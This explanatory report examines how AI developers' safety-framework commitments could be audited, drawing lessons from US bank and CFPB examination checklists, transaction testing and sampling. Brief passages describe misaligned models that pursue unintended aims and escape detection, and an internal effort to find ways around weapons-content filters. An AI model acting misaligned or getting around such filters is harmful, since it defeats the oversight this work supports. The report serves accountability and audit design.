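# Checklist and substantive review in auditing AI developers' safety commitments

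## What developers promise and what an audit of the promises can ask

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

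The idea came in 2023 from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. Anthropic published its first version that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such documents, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax, Inflection AI, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute as signatories without a published framework.

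### The usual parts

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve. A threshold is an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. One of OpenAI's is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Developers run evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold, and nine frameworks cover when or how often to run them. Seven include an intention to draw out the model's full abilities during testing, which matters because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is.

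The rest of a typical framework concerns what the developer does with the results. All twelve companies describe safeguards on deployment, such as limits on access. Eleven describe security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve address governance, meaning who inside or outside the company oversees the framework and how the company may change it.

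These counts show only that a part is present. The xAI framework has thresholds, metrics and procedures, but they are ones the company "may utilize". The counts are also slightly out of date because METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a statement in a developer's framework that it will do something, will not do something, or will do something under a stated condition. For example, Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." That version took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the newest in METR's *Published company policies*. A Risk Report is Anthropic's public account of the dangers its models pose and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anyone with the publication dates can check whether Anthropic has kept to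 this schedule.

Much of the same document is less binding. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists planned improvements, which Anthropic describes as public goals, not "hard commitments". It promises to "work toward a practice" of outside review for its Risk Reports, and sets a firm minimum only for certain cases.

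The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes some specific, quantified promises, such as giving the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees and updating the board quarterly on reports of noncompliance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that version 3.0 was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", partly because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. That goes too far for an auditor's purposes, but the complaint has force where keeping a promise would require a large sacrifice. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model above its highest threshold and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. An outsider would struggle to show that this condition had ever held.

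The wording matters more than it used to because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "comply with" the frameworks they publish, so a promise that began as voluntary can now be legally binding.

### Audit, review, examination, evaluation

Very few people can tell whether a developer keeps its commitments. Even inside the company, directors, senior managers and most employees may see little of how its safety framework works in practice, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Publishing more information would only partly help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, and that a company deciding whether its own product is safe enough to release has a conflict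 of interest. They propose letting independent experts see the confidential material and publish conclusions.

The terms for this kind of work are not settled. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They include a company's own stated policies among the things an auditor should check. Homewood and colleagues prefer to call a check against a company's own voluntary rules a "review". They keep "audit" for something more formal, usually a check against the law, which gives readers more confidence in the result.

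So the name on a report's cover is a poor guide to how thorough the review was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to address this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

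An examination is a supervisor's periodic inspection of a financial firm, made under legal powers rather than at the firm's invitation. The term is used in banking and consumer finance, where such inspections have a much longer history than in AI.

In safety frameworks, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do, where it fails, and what risks it might pose. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for analysis of companies as well as models. Evaluation results can be evidence in an audit, but they cannot replace one, because a developer might run excellent evaluations and still break its promise about when to run them.

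In 2025 outside checks on safety frameworks were mostly a proposal, and Homewood and colleagues could name only two companies, Anthropic and G42, that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. By the autumn of 2026 legislators had taken up outside auditing, a voluntary White House accord covered it, and Anthropic had pledged to host embedded third-party evaluators (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Someone now has to write the auditors' instructions, and the risk that audits decline into the "checkbox exercise" Brundage and colleagues warn of depends a good deal on them.

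### Two questions and two methods

Anyone commissioning an audit of safety commitments has to make two choices, and it is easy to treat them as one.

One choice is whether to review compliance or adequacy. A compliance review checks whether the developer did what its framework, or the law, requires. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the developer carries it out, is enough to manage the risk. A developer can pass either review and fail the other. It might comply fully with a weak framework, or miss a deadline in a strict one by a few days without endangering anyone.

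The other choice is between a checklist review and a substantive review. The result of a checklist review is the set of answers to items fixed beforehand. Each item is a question tied to one requirement and to stated evidence, with a fixed set of answers (yes, no, not applicable). In a substantive review, qualified people judge whether an arrangement is sound and works, and give their reasons.

Auditors can use either a checklist or judgement to assess both compliance and adequacy, though people tend to pair compliance with checklists and adequacy with judgement. Anthropic comes close to this pairing in its own policy. It promises a third-party review roughly once a year that "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, it asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to assess the strength of the reasoning and to say where they disagree. The examples in this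 section show each question paired with each method.

| | Checklist review | Substantive review |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did the developer do what it said? | Did Anthropic publish its latest Risk Report no more than six months after the previous one? | Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold for automated AI research? |
| Adequacy: is what it said and did enough? | Does the framework contain conditions for halting development? | Does the evidence in a Risk Report support the conclusion that the risk is low? |

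People comparing frameworks often judge their adequacy by checking which elements they contain. METR's count of elements can be used this way, although METR offers it as a description, not a grade. A missing element is much better evidence that a framework is inadequate than a present one is that it is adequate. A reader needs no expertise to see that a framework lacks conditions for halting development, which is a real gap, but finding such conditions does not show whether they would ever lead to a halt.

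Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the work involved in judging adequacy. Its section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) is an argument in eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training processes used, and direct testing of the models. Anthropic words two of the four as "unlikely" and the other two as only "somewhat unlikely". How strongly they support Claim 3 together depends on how independent they are, because one mistaken assumption behind several of them would make the combined support much weaker. A reviewer can form a view on their independence and defend it, but it is hard to see how anyone could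 have written a yes/no checklist item for it in advance.

### Compliance questions that need judgement

The remaining pairing, of compliance and judgement, causes the most trouble in practice because whether someone kept a promise sounds like a question of fact.

A yes/no checklist item is sometimes enough, or nearly enough, to check a promise. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and reported four ways it had not met the policy's literal requirements. In one case, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. A yes/no item would catch that if everyone agreed on how to count the interval, but Anthropic described the definition as ambiguous.

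The other three were harder to judge. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered better, and the policy could be read as requiring it to amend the text first. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy, a sixfold increase in scale, and Anthropic said its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind. A reviewer has to interpret the policy and know something about testing models to decide whether each of these is a breach. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk, which is the company's own answer to the adequacy question.

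A single commitment can also raise both kinds of question. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to match or exceed the combined abilities of the outsiders in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October 2026. An auditor can easily check the date, but it takes an assessment to decide whether the company's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. Anthropic planned to make that assessment itself, in its own report, so an auditor who ticks "met by target date" is also accepting Anthropic's assessment.

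The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Under its policy, the threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

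Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means a gain of about 81 in one year, not 18. Anthropic adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, since doubling the input may not double the progress.

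This wording is precise, but a reviewer cannot look up the answer in a record. The reviewer has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI assistance, and then how much of the difference to credit to automation. The words "or expect" also require a forecast.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026, after seeing a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is a good reason to assess the level of risk separately from whether a threshold has been crossed.

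Five days later, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the document accompanying its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

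Other duties depend on the answer. Anthropic must complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if, in the judgement of the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company alongside the board), the missing passages would stop an outside reader from meaningfully assessing the conclusions. A checklist could include an item on whether the external review took place, and "not applicable" might be the correct answer. An auditor who accepts that answer without looking further is relying on the company's own judgement of both conditions. Since the November determination rests on expected progress while the duty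 applies to particular models, it is unclear from the text whether the next Risk Report will trigger the review.

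## How a bank or consumer-finance examination is conducted

Anthropic's own conclusions help determine whether it must commission a full external review. A US lender has much less say over its examinations, because its supervisor decides when to examine it, what to look at and what counts as a finding, and has legal powers to enforce those decisions.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that examines how lenders treat their customers. According to the overview chapter of its examination manual (CFPB, 2017), the firms it covers include banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, mortgage companies, payday lenders, private student lenders, and the larger firms in some other markets. Its examiners check whether a firm obeys federal consumer law, find out what systems it has for doing so, and look for risks to consumers.

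The CFPB's *Examinations* (2017), the manual's chapter on procedure, covers the steps from planning to the final report. The bureau revised it in February 2019, so small details may have changed. The table follows both chapters.

| Step | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Fixed questions or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms | Market size and share, complaints, past findings | The bureau | Priorities for examination | Judgement, using data |
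| Risk assessment | Risks of the business, strength of controls | Examiners | A view of the overall risk to consumers | Judgement in a set format |
| Scoping | Risk assessment, public and government records | Examiner in charge, with the bureau's approval | Scope summary | Judgement under set headings |
| Information request | Scope, a first conversation with managers | Examiner in charge | A list of documents and data for the firm to supply | A template, cut down by judgement |
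| Interviews and observation | Staff, call centres, branches | Examination team | Notes | Mostly judgement |
| Transaction testing | A sample of files | Examination team | Files that pass or fail | Mostly fixed questions |
| Preliminary findings | The evidence, advice from headquarters | Examiner in charge | A closing meeting with managers | Judgement |
| Report or supervisory letter | The draft, comments from other regulators | Examiner in charge, subject to review | Findings, and in a report a rating | Judgement in a set format |
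| Corrective action | Findings | The bureau | Required actions with deadlines | Judgement |
| Follow-up | The firm's progress, new complaints | Bureau staff | An updated view of the firm's risk, sometimes enforcement | Judgement, with dates to check |

### Before the visit

The CFPB ranks product lines rather than whole companies, comparing each line with the same line at other firms. A large bank might count as six lines (car loans, credit cards, deposit accounts, international transfers, mortgage origination and mortgage servicing) and a mortgage company as two. Staff start with a firm's market share, because a bigger firm can harm more people, then adjust for what the bureau calls "field and market intelligence", which includes earlier findings, the strength of the firm's compliance system, and the number and severity of complaints. They also weigh the size of the whole market and the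 risks of the products sold in it.

The overview gives no formula for combining these factors, so two officials could reasonably pick different firms from the same data. The CFPB (2026) tells newly supervised companies in *An Introduction to CFPB's Exams of Financial Companies* that not every firm gets an examination. The bureau also runs target reviews of a single firm, for instance after many complaints, and horizontal reviews of one product or practice at several firms.

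Examiners then assess the risk in more detail. The first version of the manual included a table for this, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFPB Releases First Version of its Supervision and Examination Manual* (2011). The table compares inherent risk, which comes with the business itself, with the examined firm's controls, which are the policies, processes and technical measures that reduce that risk. The more inherent risk examiners find, the stronger the controls have to be. The table is fixed, but examiners need judgement to assess both the inherent risk and the controls.

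The examiner in charge next writes a scope summary, starting from material that the government already has or that is public, such as past reports, complaint databases, securities filings, newspaper articles and the firm's website. By law the bureau must use such material as far as it can before asking the firm for more. The summary lists what the team will do under five headings: the compliance management system, unfair or deceptive practices, fair lending, issues from complaints, and specific regulations. (A compliance management system is the board oversight, policies, training, monitoring and complaint handling that a firm uses to keep to the law.) After the examination, the examiner in charge adds any changes to the scope, the reasons for them, and a recommended scope for next time. Recording the reasons is useful because an examiner can miss a problem by leaving an area out.

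For most full examinations, the examiner in charge contacts the firm about 60 days before the visit. They discuss which records exist, where the firm keeps them and which staff should be available. The bureau has a template for the information request, but the examiner is supposed to remove anything irrelevant to the firm and state the period the documents should cover.

### At the firm

The visit opens with a meeting between the examiners and the firm's managers. The examiners then interview senior managers, compliance officers, loan officers and others, and watch work at places such as call centres and branches. The CFPB's *Compliance Management Review* (2017) divides the review of the compliance system into five modules, which cover the board and management, the compliance programme, outside service providers, violations and consumer harm, and the examiner's conclusions. The violations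 module does not appear in every review, but the other four generally do.

In transaction testing, examiners pull a sample of the firm's files and compare what the firm did with its own policies and with the law. For example, an examiner might compare the fee a lender disclosed at the start of a loan with the fee the customer paid. If the law or the policy required the two to match and they don't, the file is an exception. The examiner can write this check down before opening any files and apply it to every file in the sample.

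File review is the part of an examination closest to a checklist. It can reveal what interviews miss, such as a procedure that a compliance officer sincerely describes but staff stopped following months ago. Examiners still have to decide which files to pull and whether a few exceptions reflect an isolated mistake or a faulty system. The files alone may not show the cause, so examiners often need to go back to the staff and the written procedures.

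Examiners keep workpapers throughout the examination, including completed checklists, written findings, interview notes and copies of documents. The bureau expects a knowledgeable reviewer to be able to understand from these workpapers how the examiner reached each conclusion. The examiner in charge records sign-off on the workpapers in a separate checklist. A manager should then sign off, and an internal quality-control review follows. So even where a conclusion depends on judgement, the bureau uses a checklist to make sure the evidence for it is on file.

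### Findings and follow-up

The examiner in charge meets the firm's contact person regularly during the visit to discuss findings, so they should not surprise the firm. Examiners must consult headquarters if they see signs of discrimination, unfair or deceptive practices, or other violations. At the closing meeting, managers hear the preliminary findings, the corrections the bureau expects and the recommended rating. The rating runs from 1 (best) to 5 and reflects how well the firm's compliance management system works.

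Managers at the CFPB review the draft report before it becomes final, and if it concerns an insured bank, the bank's main regulator gets at least 30 days to comment. Even after that, a finding that a firm broke the law is not a formal determination by the bureau or its director. The bureau treats it as part of a process for getting the firm to comply.

For each area, the report gives a conclusion, the supporting analysis and any corrective action the firm must take, with a deadline. The more serious items become "matters requiring attention", which go to the board of directors. The examiner in charge is supposed to include repeat deficiencies here too. Recommendations are for work that is already satisfactory, and the bureau does not follow up on them. If the proposed rating is 3 or worse, or the bureau is considering enforcement, its staff must meet the board in person. Some reviews end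 with a supervisory letter instead of a full report.

Afterwards, bureau staff monitor the firm through calls, meetings and reports, and check its progress on the corrective actions. What they learn affects the timing and scope of the next examination. Most matters end there, but if a problem is serious enough, the bureau can open an enforcement case and obtain refunds, damages, penalties and limits on the firm's business. It has no criminal powers and must refer evidence of crimes to the Department of Justice.

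### The power to look and the duty of secrecy

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 created the CFPB and gave it authority to examine firms. Examiners can ask for policies, ledgers, internal audits and customer data without first alleging wrongdoing. The bureau's enforcement staff conduct investigations separately and can use subpoenas and other formal demands for documents and testimony.

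Banking agencies have an older version of this authority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, call it "visitorial powers" in the Federal Register (2026). They derive it from the statutes that let them examine banks and require reports, and it allows them to raise a concern before a bank has broken any law. The agencies note that instructions to examiners in 1951 already described matters requiring attention as one of the most important parts of the report.

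In return for this access, the CFPB treats examination reports and ratings as highly confidential. The firm may not disclose them except as regulations allow. The bureau reasons that managers and examiners will speak more frankly if neither expects the conversation to become public. It quotes a federal appeals court, which held that supervision depends on an informal and more or less continuous flow of communication.

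The argument for secrecy is reasonable, but secrecy prevents customers and investors from seeing which firms did badly, and outside researchers from checking whether examiners were thorough. The public learns about a particular firm mainly when a regulator takes public enforcement action. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to publish their conclusions, so a company that opened its records to such an auditor would risk having unfavorable conclusions published, a risk that a bank under examination does not take.

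### Examining a bank for safety and soundness

The CFPB looks at risks to customers, while OCC examiners in a safety-and-soundness examination assess risks to the bank by reviewing, among other things, its capital, loan quality, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes.

The OCC also has less choice about which firms to examine. The law requires a full-scope, on-site examination of every bank every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations* (2025). Examiners analyse a community bank's main financial indicators off-site each quarter. Otherwise the two kinds of examination are similar. OCC examiners fit the scope to the bank's size, complexity and risks, test transactions where they see a need, and issue matters requiring attention. They probably rely more on judgement than CFPB examiners do. Much of consumer law sets exact requirements, such as what a lender must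 disclose, but no rule defines prudent lending as exactly.

### The CFPB's "humility" pledge

On 21 November 2025, the CFPB began requiring examiners to read each firm a "humility pledge" before starting an examination (Bloomberg Government, *CFPB Eyes Constrained Bank Exams as Part of ‘Humility’ Pledge*, 2025). At the time, the agency also claimed to be running out of money.

In the pledge, the CFPB (2025) promises to stay within the defined scope of an examination and to stop asking for "expansive data sets". Examinations, which used to take eight weeks, will be shorter. The bureau will encourage examiners to finish promptly and under budget, and reward those who do. Findings and matters requiring attention will focus on patterns of violations that cause "tangible and identifiable consumer harm", though matters requiring attention can also cover clear violations of disclosure rules. A firm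 that thinks its examiners have broken the pledge can complain to either of two named officials.

The CFPB announced all this in unusually hostile language, accusing the division's previous leaders of "thuggery" and describing the division under them as a weapon. Its more practical complaints were about unnecessary staff, travel costs and irrelevant questions. Its April 2026 introduction for newly supervised firms is much calmer but repeats the limits on scope and on matters requiring attention.

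The written steps of an examination have barely changed. According to the CFPB's *Supervision Exam Manual* page, the overview dates from 2017 and the procedure chapter from 2019. The bureau revised its templates for reports and supervisory letters in March 2026. In July it updated the procedures for mortgage servicing, reverse mortgage servicing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. The update to the basic equal-credit review followed a new rule, according to Inside Mortgage Finance. The July table of contents of the CFPB's *Supervision and Examination Manual* (2026) still has separate sections for the examination process, the compliance management system, particular products and particular laws.

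The larger change is that weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone now get lower priority. Under the manual's rating system, a firm can get a poor rating without any violations, because a weak compliance system may lead to violations later. The April introduction still allows matters requiring attention for such weaknesses, but says they will "focus on" patterns of harmful violations and clear disclosure failures. The CFPB's *Supervision Overview* currently lists poor controls over consumer information as a priority only when they result in "actual loss to consumers".

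It is hard to tell how much this has weakened examinations in practice. Mondaq's *CFPB Signals Sharp Reduction in Oversight Amid Shift to Virtual Exams* relays reports that examinations in 2026 would be fewer and all remote. Examiners can still test files remotely, but they will find it harder to watch how staff work.

Examiners may also feel less free to speak. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Reuters Reports on Internal CFPB Warning to Examiners* (2026) describes an email of 13 May, shortly after examinations resumed, in which the chief examiner warned staff that "inflammatory or newsworthy" remarks would have unpleasant consequences for them. Reuters published only extracts, so the context is missing. The law-firm blog notes that financial firms have generally welcomed the promise of more predictable examinations, while consumer advocates fear weaker protection. It also reports first-hand that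 a recent information request was "quite thorough", which is some evidence that examinations have not become superficial.

### The OCC drops fixed requirements for community banks

The OCC has gone further in removing fixed steps. In October 2025 it announced that from 1 January 2026 it would end every examination requirement for community banks that came only from its own policy. It defines these as banks with up to $30 billion in assets. Until then, its examiners had to assess fair lending risk in every examination cycle and test transactions for flood insurance at least once every three cycles. They also had to follow up on open matters requiring attention every quarter, unless a manager approved a different timetable.

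Examiners must still do what the law requires, such as determining at each scheduled examination whether a bank complies with the flood insurance programme. But the law does not prescribe a method, so examiners now test files only if they think the risk justifies it. The OCC says it made this change to reduce the burden on banks that are mostly well run and low-risk. It does not want examiners testing transactions "solely for the sake of completing procedures".

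That complaint about routine testing is fair, but it can also find problems where nobody suspected any. An examiner who tests only the areas judged to be high-risk can miss problems elsewhere if that judgment is wrong.

The OCC still uses some fixed procedures. FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* reports a new, shorter set of minimum procedures for anti-money-laundering examinations at community banks, in force from 1 February 2026. In a May news release, the OCC (2026) said that it requires examiners to use an updated resource for technology and cybersecurity examinations, and that it was still rewriting its guidance on the activities it had made optional.

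### A narrower definition of unsafe banking

The OCC and the FDIC also proposed a rule in October 2025 to limit what examiners can criticize. They finalized it on 27 August 2026, effective 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Alongside the rule, the OCC published its internal manual on matters requiring attention for the first time, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

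An "unsafe or unsound practice" is one of the grounds on which the agencies can order a bank to stop doing something, fine it or end its deposit insurance. The statute does not define the phrase. Under the new definition in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must go against generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

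The standard for a matter requiring attention is lower. Examiners can issue one if they could reasonably expect the harm under current or foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has actually violated banking law. The agencies intend to cite only substantive violations, though, such as repeated ones or those involving misconduct by insiders. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

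The definition excludes risks to a bank's reputation unless they bear on its financial condition. The agencies cite a 1981 decision in which an appeals court warned that a regulator could justify almost any intervention by claiming that the public might lose confidence in a bank.

The agencies' main reason for the rule is that examiners and banks should pay more attention to material financial risks than to policies, processes and paperwork. Critics replied that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that it may be too late to act once serious harm is likely. The agencies answered that the critics had not demonstrated the link, and that examiners could still issue matters requiring attention before that point. They gave the example of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They argued that a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout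 2022, so examiners could have acted on a bank's vulnerability to it under the new standard.

This is a good answer for interest rates, which affect a bank's finances directly. It is less convincing for process failures, whose financial effect is harder to trace in advance. The agencies accept that some could qualify, such as running computer systems that no longer receive security updates.

The agencies also conceded one point and kept their earlier standards for individual bankers. The original proposal covered individuals as well as banks, so someone who lent recklessly at a very large bank could have escaped action because the losses were small for a bank of that size.

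Several commenters asked the agencies to replace examiners' judgement with more exact standards, such as a list of prudent practices, a 51 percent threshold for "likely", or a minimum dollar amount or percentage for "material". The agencies rejected all of these, arguing that nobody can measure the probability of future harm so precisely and that requiring a number "would give a false sense of precision". Examiners must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and tell the bank the basis for a finding, which should help it decide whether to appeal.

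## Yes/no checklists: how an item works and what it can establish

The OCC and the FDIC refused to put a number on "likely" or "material". Many consumer-protection rules contain numbers, such as a deadline in days or a limit in dollars, which makes them much easier to turn into yes/no questions. For these rules, US agencies give their examiners checklists with columns for yes, no and NA (not applicable).

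### The parts of an item

A bank generally has to warn customers before changing the terms of their savings accounts to their disadvantage. The CFPB's *Truth in Savings Act* (2012), a chapter of its examination manual, has a checklist item on how early the bank must warn them.

| Part | In this item |
|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Regulation DD, section 1030.5(a)(1): at least 30 days' notice of a change that may reduce the yield or otherwise hurts the customer |
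| Exceptions | Variable-rate changes, check-printing fees, time accounts of one month or less |
| Question | Did the bank mail or deliver the notice at least 30 days before the change took effect? |
| Evidence | The notice, the date the bank sent it, the date of the change |
| Permitted answers | Yes, no, NA |
| Result of a "no" | A possible deficiency or violation, which the examiner looks into |

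The printed item contains only the question, the citation and three boxes. The examiner finds the exceptions in the next item and has to work out what evidence would settle the question. Regulation DD requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for two years, but a bank can meet that duty with sample notices and a procedure for sending them on time. From these alone, the examiner can establish that the notices and procedure were suitable, but not that a particular customer's letter went out on time.

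In the OCC's *EFTA Worksheet*, which covers card payments, ATM withdrawals and other electronic transfers, a "no" means a possible deficiency if the examiner is reading the bank's policies, and a possible violation if the examiner is testing transactions. The examiner has to explain every "no" in the workpapers. The same rule applies in *Regulation DD* (2007), the OCC's checklist for savings accounts. A "no" shows only a possible problem because the bank may have a good answer, such as an exception the examiner overlooked. The checklist also has no legal force. The CFPB describes its manual as internal guidance and warns against using it as a legal reference, so a finding of a violation has to rest on the regulation itself.

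The OCC does not ask examiners to explain an NA, so a wrong one is easy to miss. An examiner who mistakenly treats a change as exempt never counts the 30 days.

### Questions that resist a yes or no

The agencies write most items by turning a sentence of the regulation into a question. This works well if the sentence sets out a duty, but some sentences give permission. One item in the CFPB checklist is whether the bank chooses to state the maturity of a time account as a term ("1 year") instead of a date. Either is legal in that setting, so a "no" is not a violation. Anyone who counted the "no" answers to measure a bank's compliance would have to exclude items like this.

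Other items combine several questions. The first item in the CFPB's savings checklist is whether the bank makes its disclosures clearly and conspicuously, in writing, and in a form the customer may keep. The National Credit Union Administration's (NCUA) checklist opens with almost the same item. A "no" does not show which of the three conditions failed. The last two are close to plain facts, while "clearly and conspicuously" depends on who is reading.

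The most awkward example is item 46 of the OCC worksheet, on whether a bank's overdraft programme incorporates "the agency's guidance as applicable". Answering it takes a substantive review, because the examiner has to read the guidance, decide which parts apply and assess the whole programme against them. The instructions do not require reasons for a "yes", so a later reader cannot tell how good the review was.

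### A policy on paper and a tested file

Items 36 and 37 of the OCC worksheet look alike but require different evidence. Both concern customers who report an error, such as a withdrawal they did not make. Item 36 covers whether the bank has procedures to investigate and resolve these reports within 10 business days, with some exceptions. Item 37 covers whether the bank tells the customer the result within three business days of finishing its investigation and corrects an error within one business day of confirming it.

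An examiner can answer item 36 by reading the bank's procedures. To answer item 37 properly, the examiner needs a sample of real complaints and the dates from each. A bank could earn a "yes" on item 36 even if its staff ignored the procedures and took months over every complaint.

Many items don't specify what kind of evidence they need. The question "Does the institution provide" a disclosure could refer to the bank's policy or to what its staff do. To address this, the OCC has examiners underline one of four uses at the top of the worksheet: audit, training, bank policies or transaction testing. Without that mark, a later reader could not tell whether a column of "yes" answers came from a policy manual or from customers' files.

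The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001) encourages banks to write down their control procedures in every area, but adds that "having them is not enough" because staff must also understand and follow them. Examiners use internal control questionnaires to help assess each area and document their conclusions. They then validate the controls by asking staff, watching them work and testing, more thoroughly where they have greater concerns. At the end they rate the bank's internal control as strong, satisfactory or weak, a judgement that the questionnaires support but do not determine. The OCC's *Internal Control Questionnaires/Verification Procedures* (2007) collects questionnaires from across the agency's handbook, together with verification procedures.

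In practice, examiners may never check the files. Under the CFPB's savings procedures, they first review policies, training materials and the bank's own audits, then test transactions if they notice weaknesses or other risks. This saves effort at well-run banks, but a bank with convincing paperwork and poor practice has a fair chance of avoiding transaction testing, the step most likely to expose it, unless complaints or interviews reveal the problem.

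Examining privacy notices is the closest banking equivalent to checking an AI developer against its own framework. US law requires financial firms to tell customers what personal information they collect and share, and usually to let them opt out of some of the sharing. Under the FDIC's *Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (Privacy of Consumer Financial Information)* (2021), examiners check whether a bank does what it tells its customers it does. They also check any voluntary promises in the notice, meaning policies "that exceed regulatory requirements".

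At banks that share information most widely, the FDIC examiner selects some of the outside companies that receive customer information and obtains a sample of what the bank sent them. The examiner compares the types of information and recipient with those in the bank's privacy notice, then checks the data against a sample of customers' opt-out requests to see whether it includes anyone who opted out. These comparisons produce fairly definite answers. The FDIC also has a long yes/no checklist for privacy, but examiners use it only if they need more detail. The sample of shared data is stronger evidence than the answers to most of the checklist, which largely concerns the content and delivery of notices.

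### What 59 clean files show

Testing a sample only tells an examiner about the other files if some arithmetic connects them. Suppose a share *p* of a bank's files contain an exception. A file drawn at random is then sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* files drawn at random are all sound with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With an exception rate of 5% and a sample of 59 files, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if 5% or more of the bank's files were faulty, the examiner would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of drawing 59 clean ones. An examiner who finds 59 clean files can therefore rule out an exception rate of 5% or more at the 95% confidence level. A sample of 58 would be slightly too small, because the chance would be 5.1%.

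Ruling out lower rates takes many more files. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

| Exception rate to rule out | Clean files needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 59 files can miss a low fault rate. If 1% of the files were faulty, an examiner would still draw 59 clean ones about 55% of the time, and at a lender with 200,000 loans that 1% would be 2,000 customers. If the sample contains one exception, the examiner needs 93 files instead of 59 to rule out a 5% fault rate.

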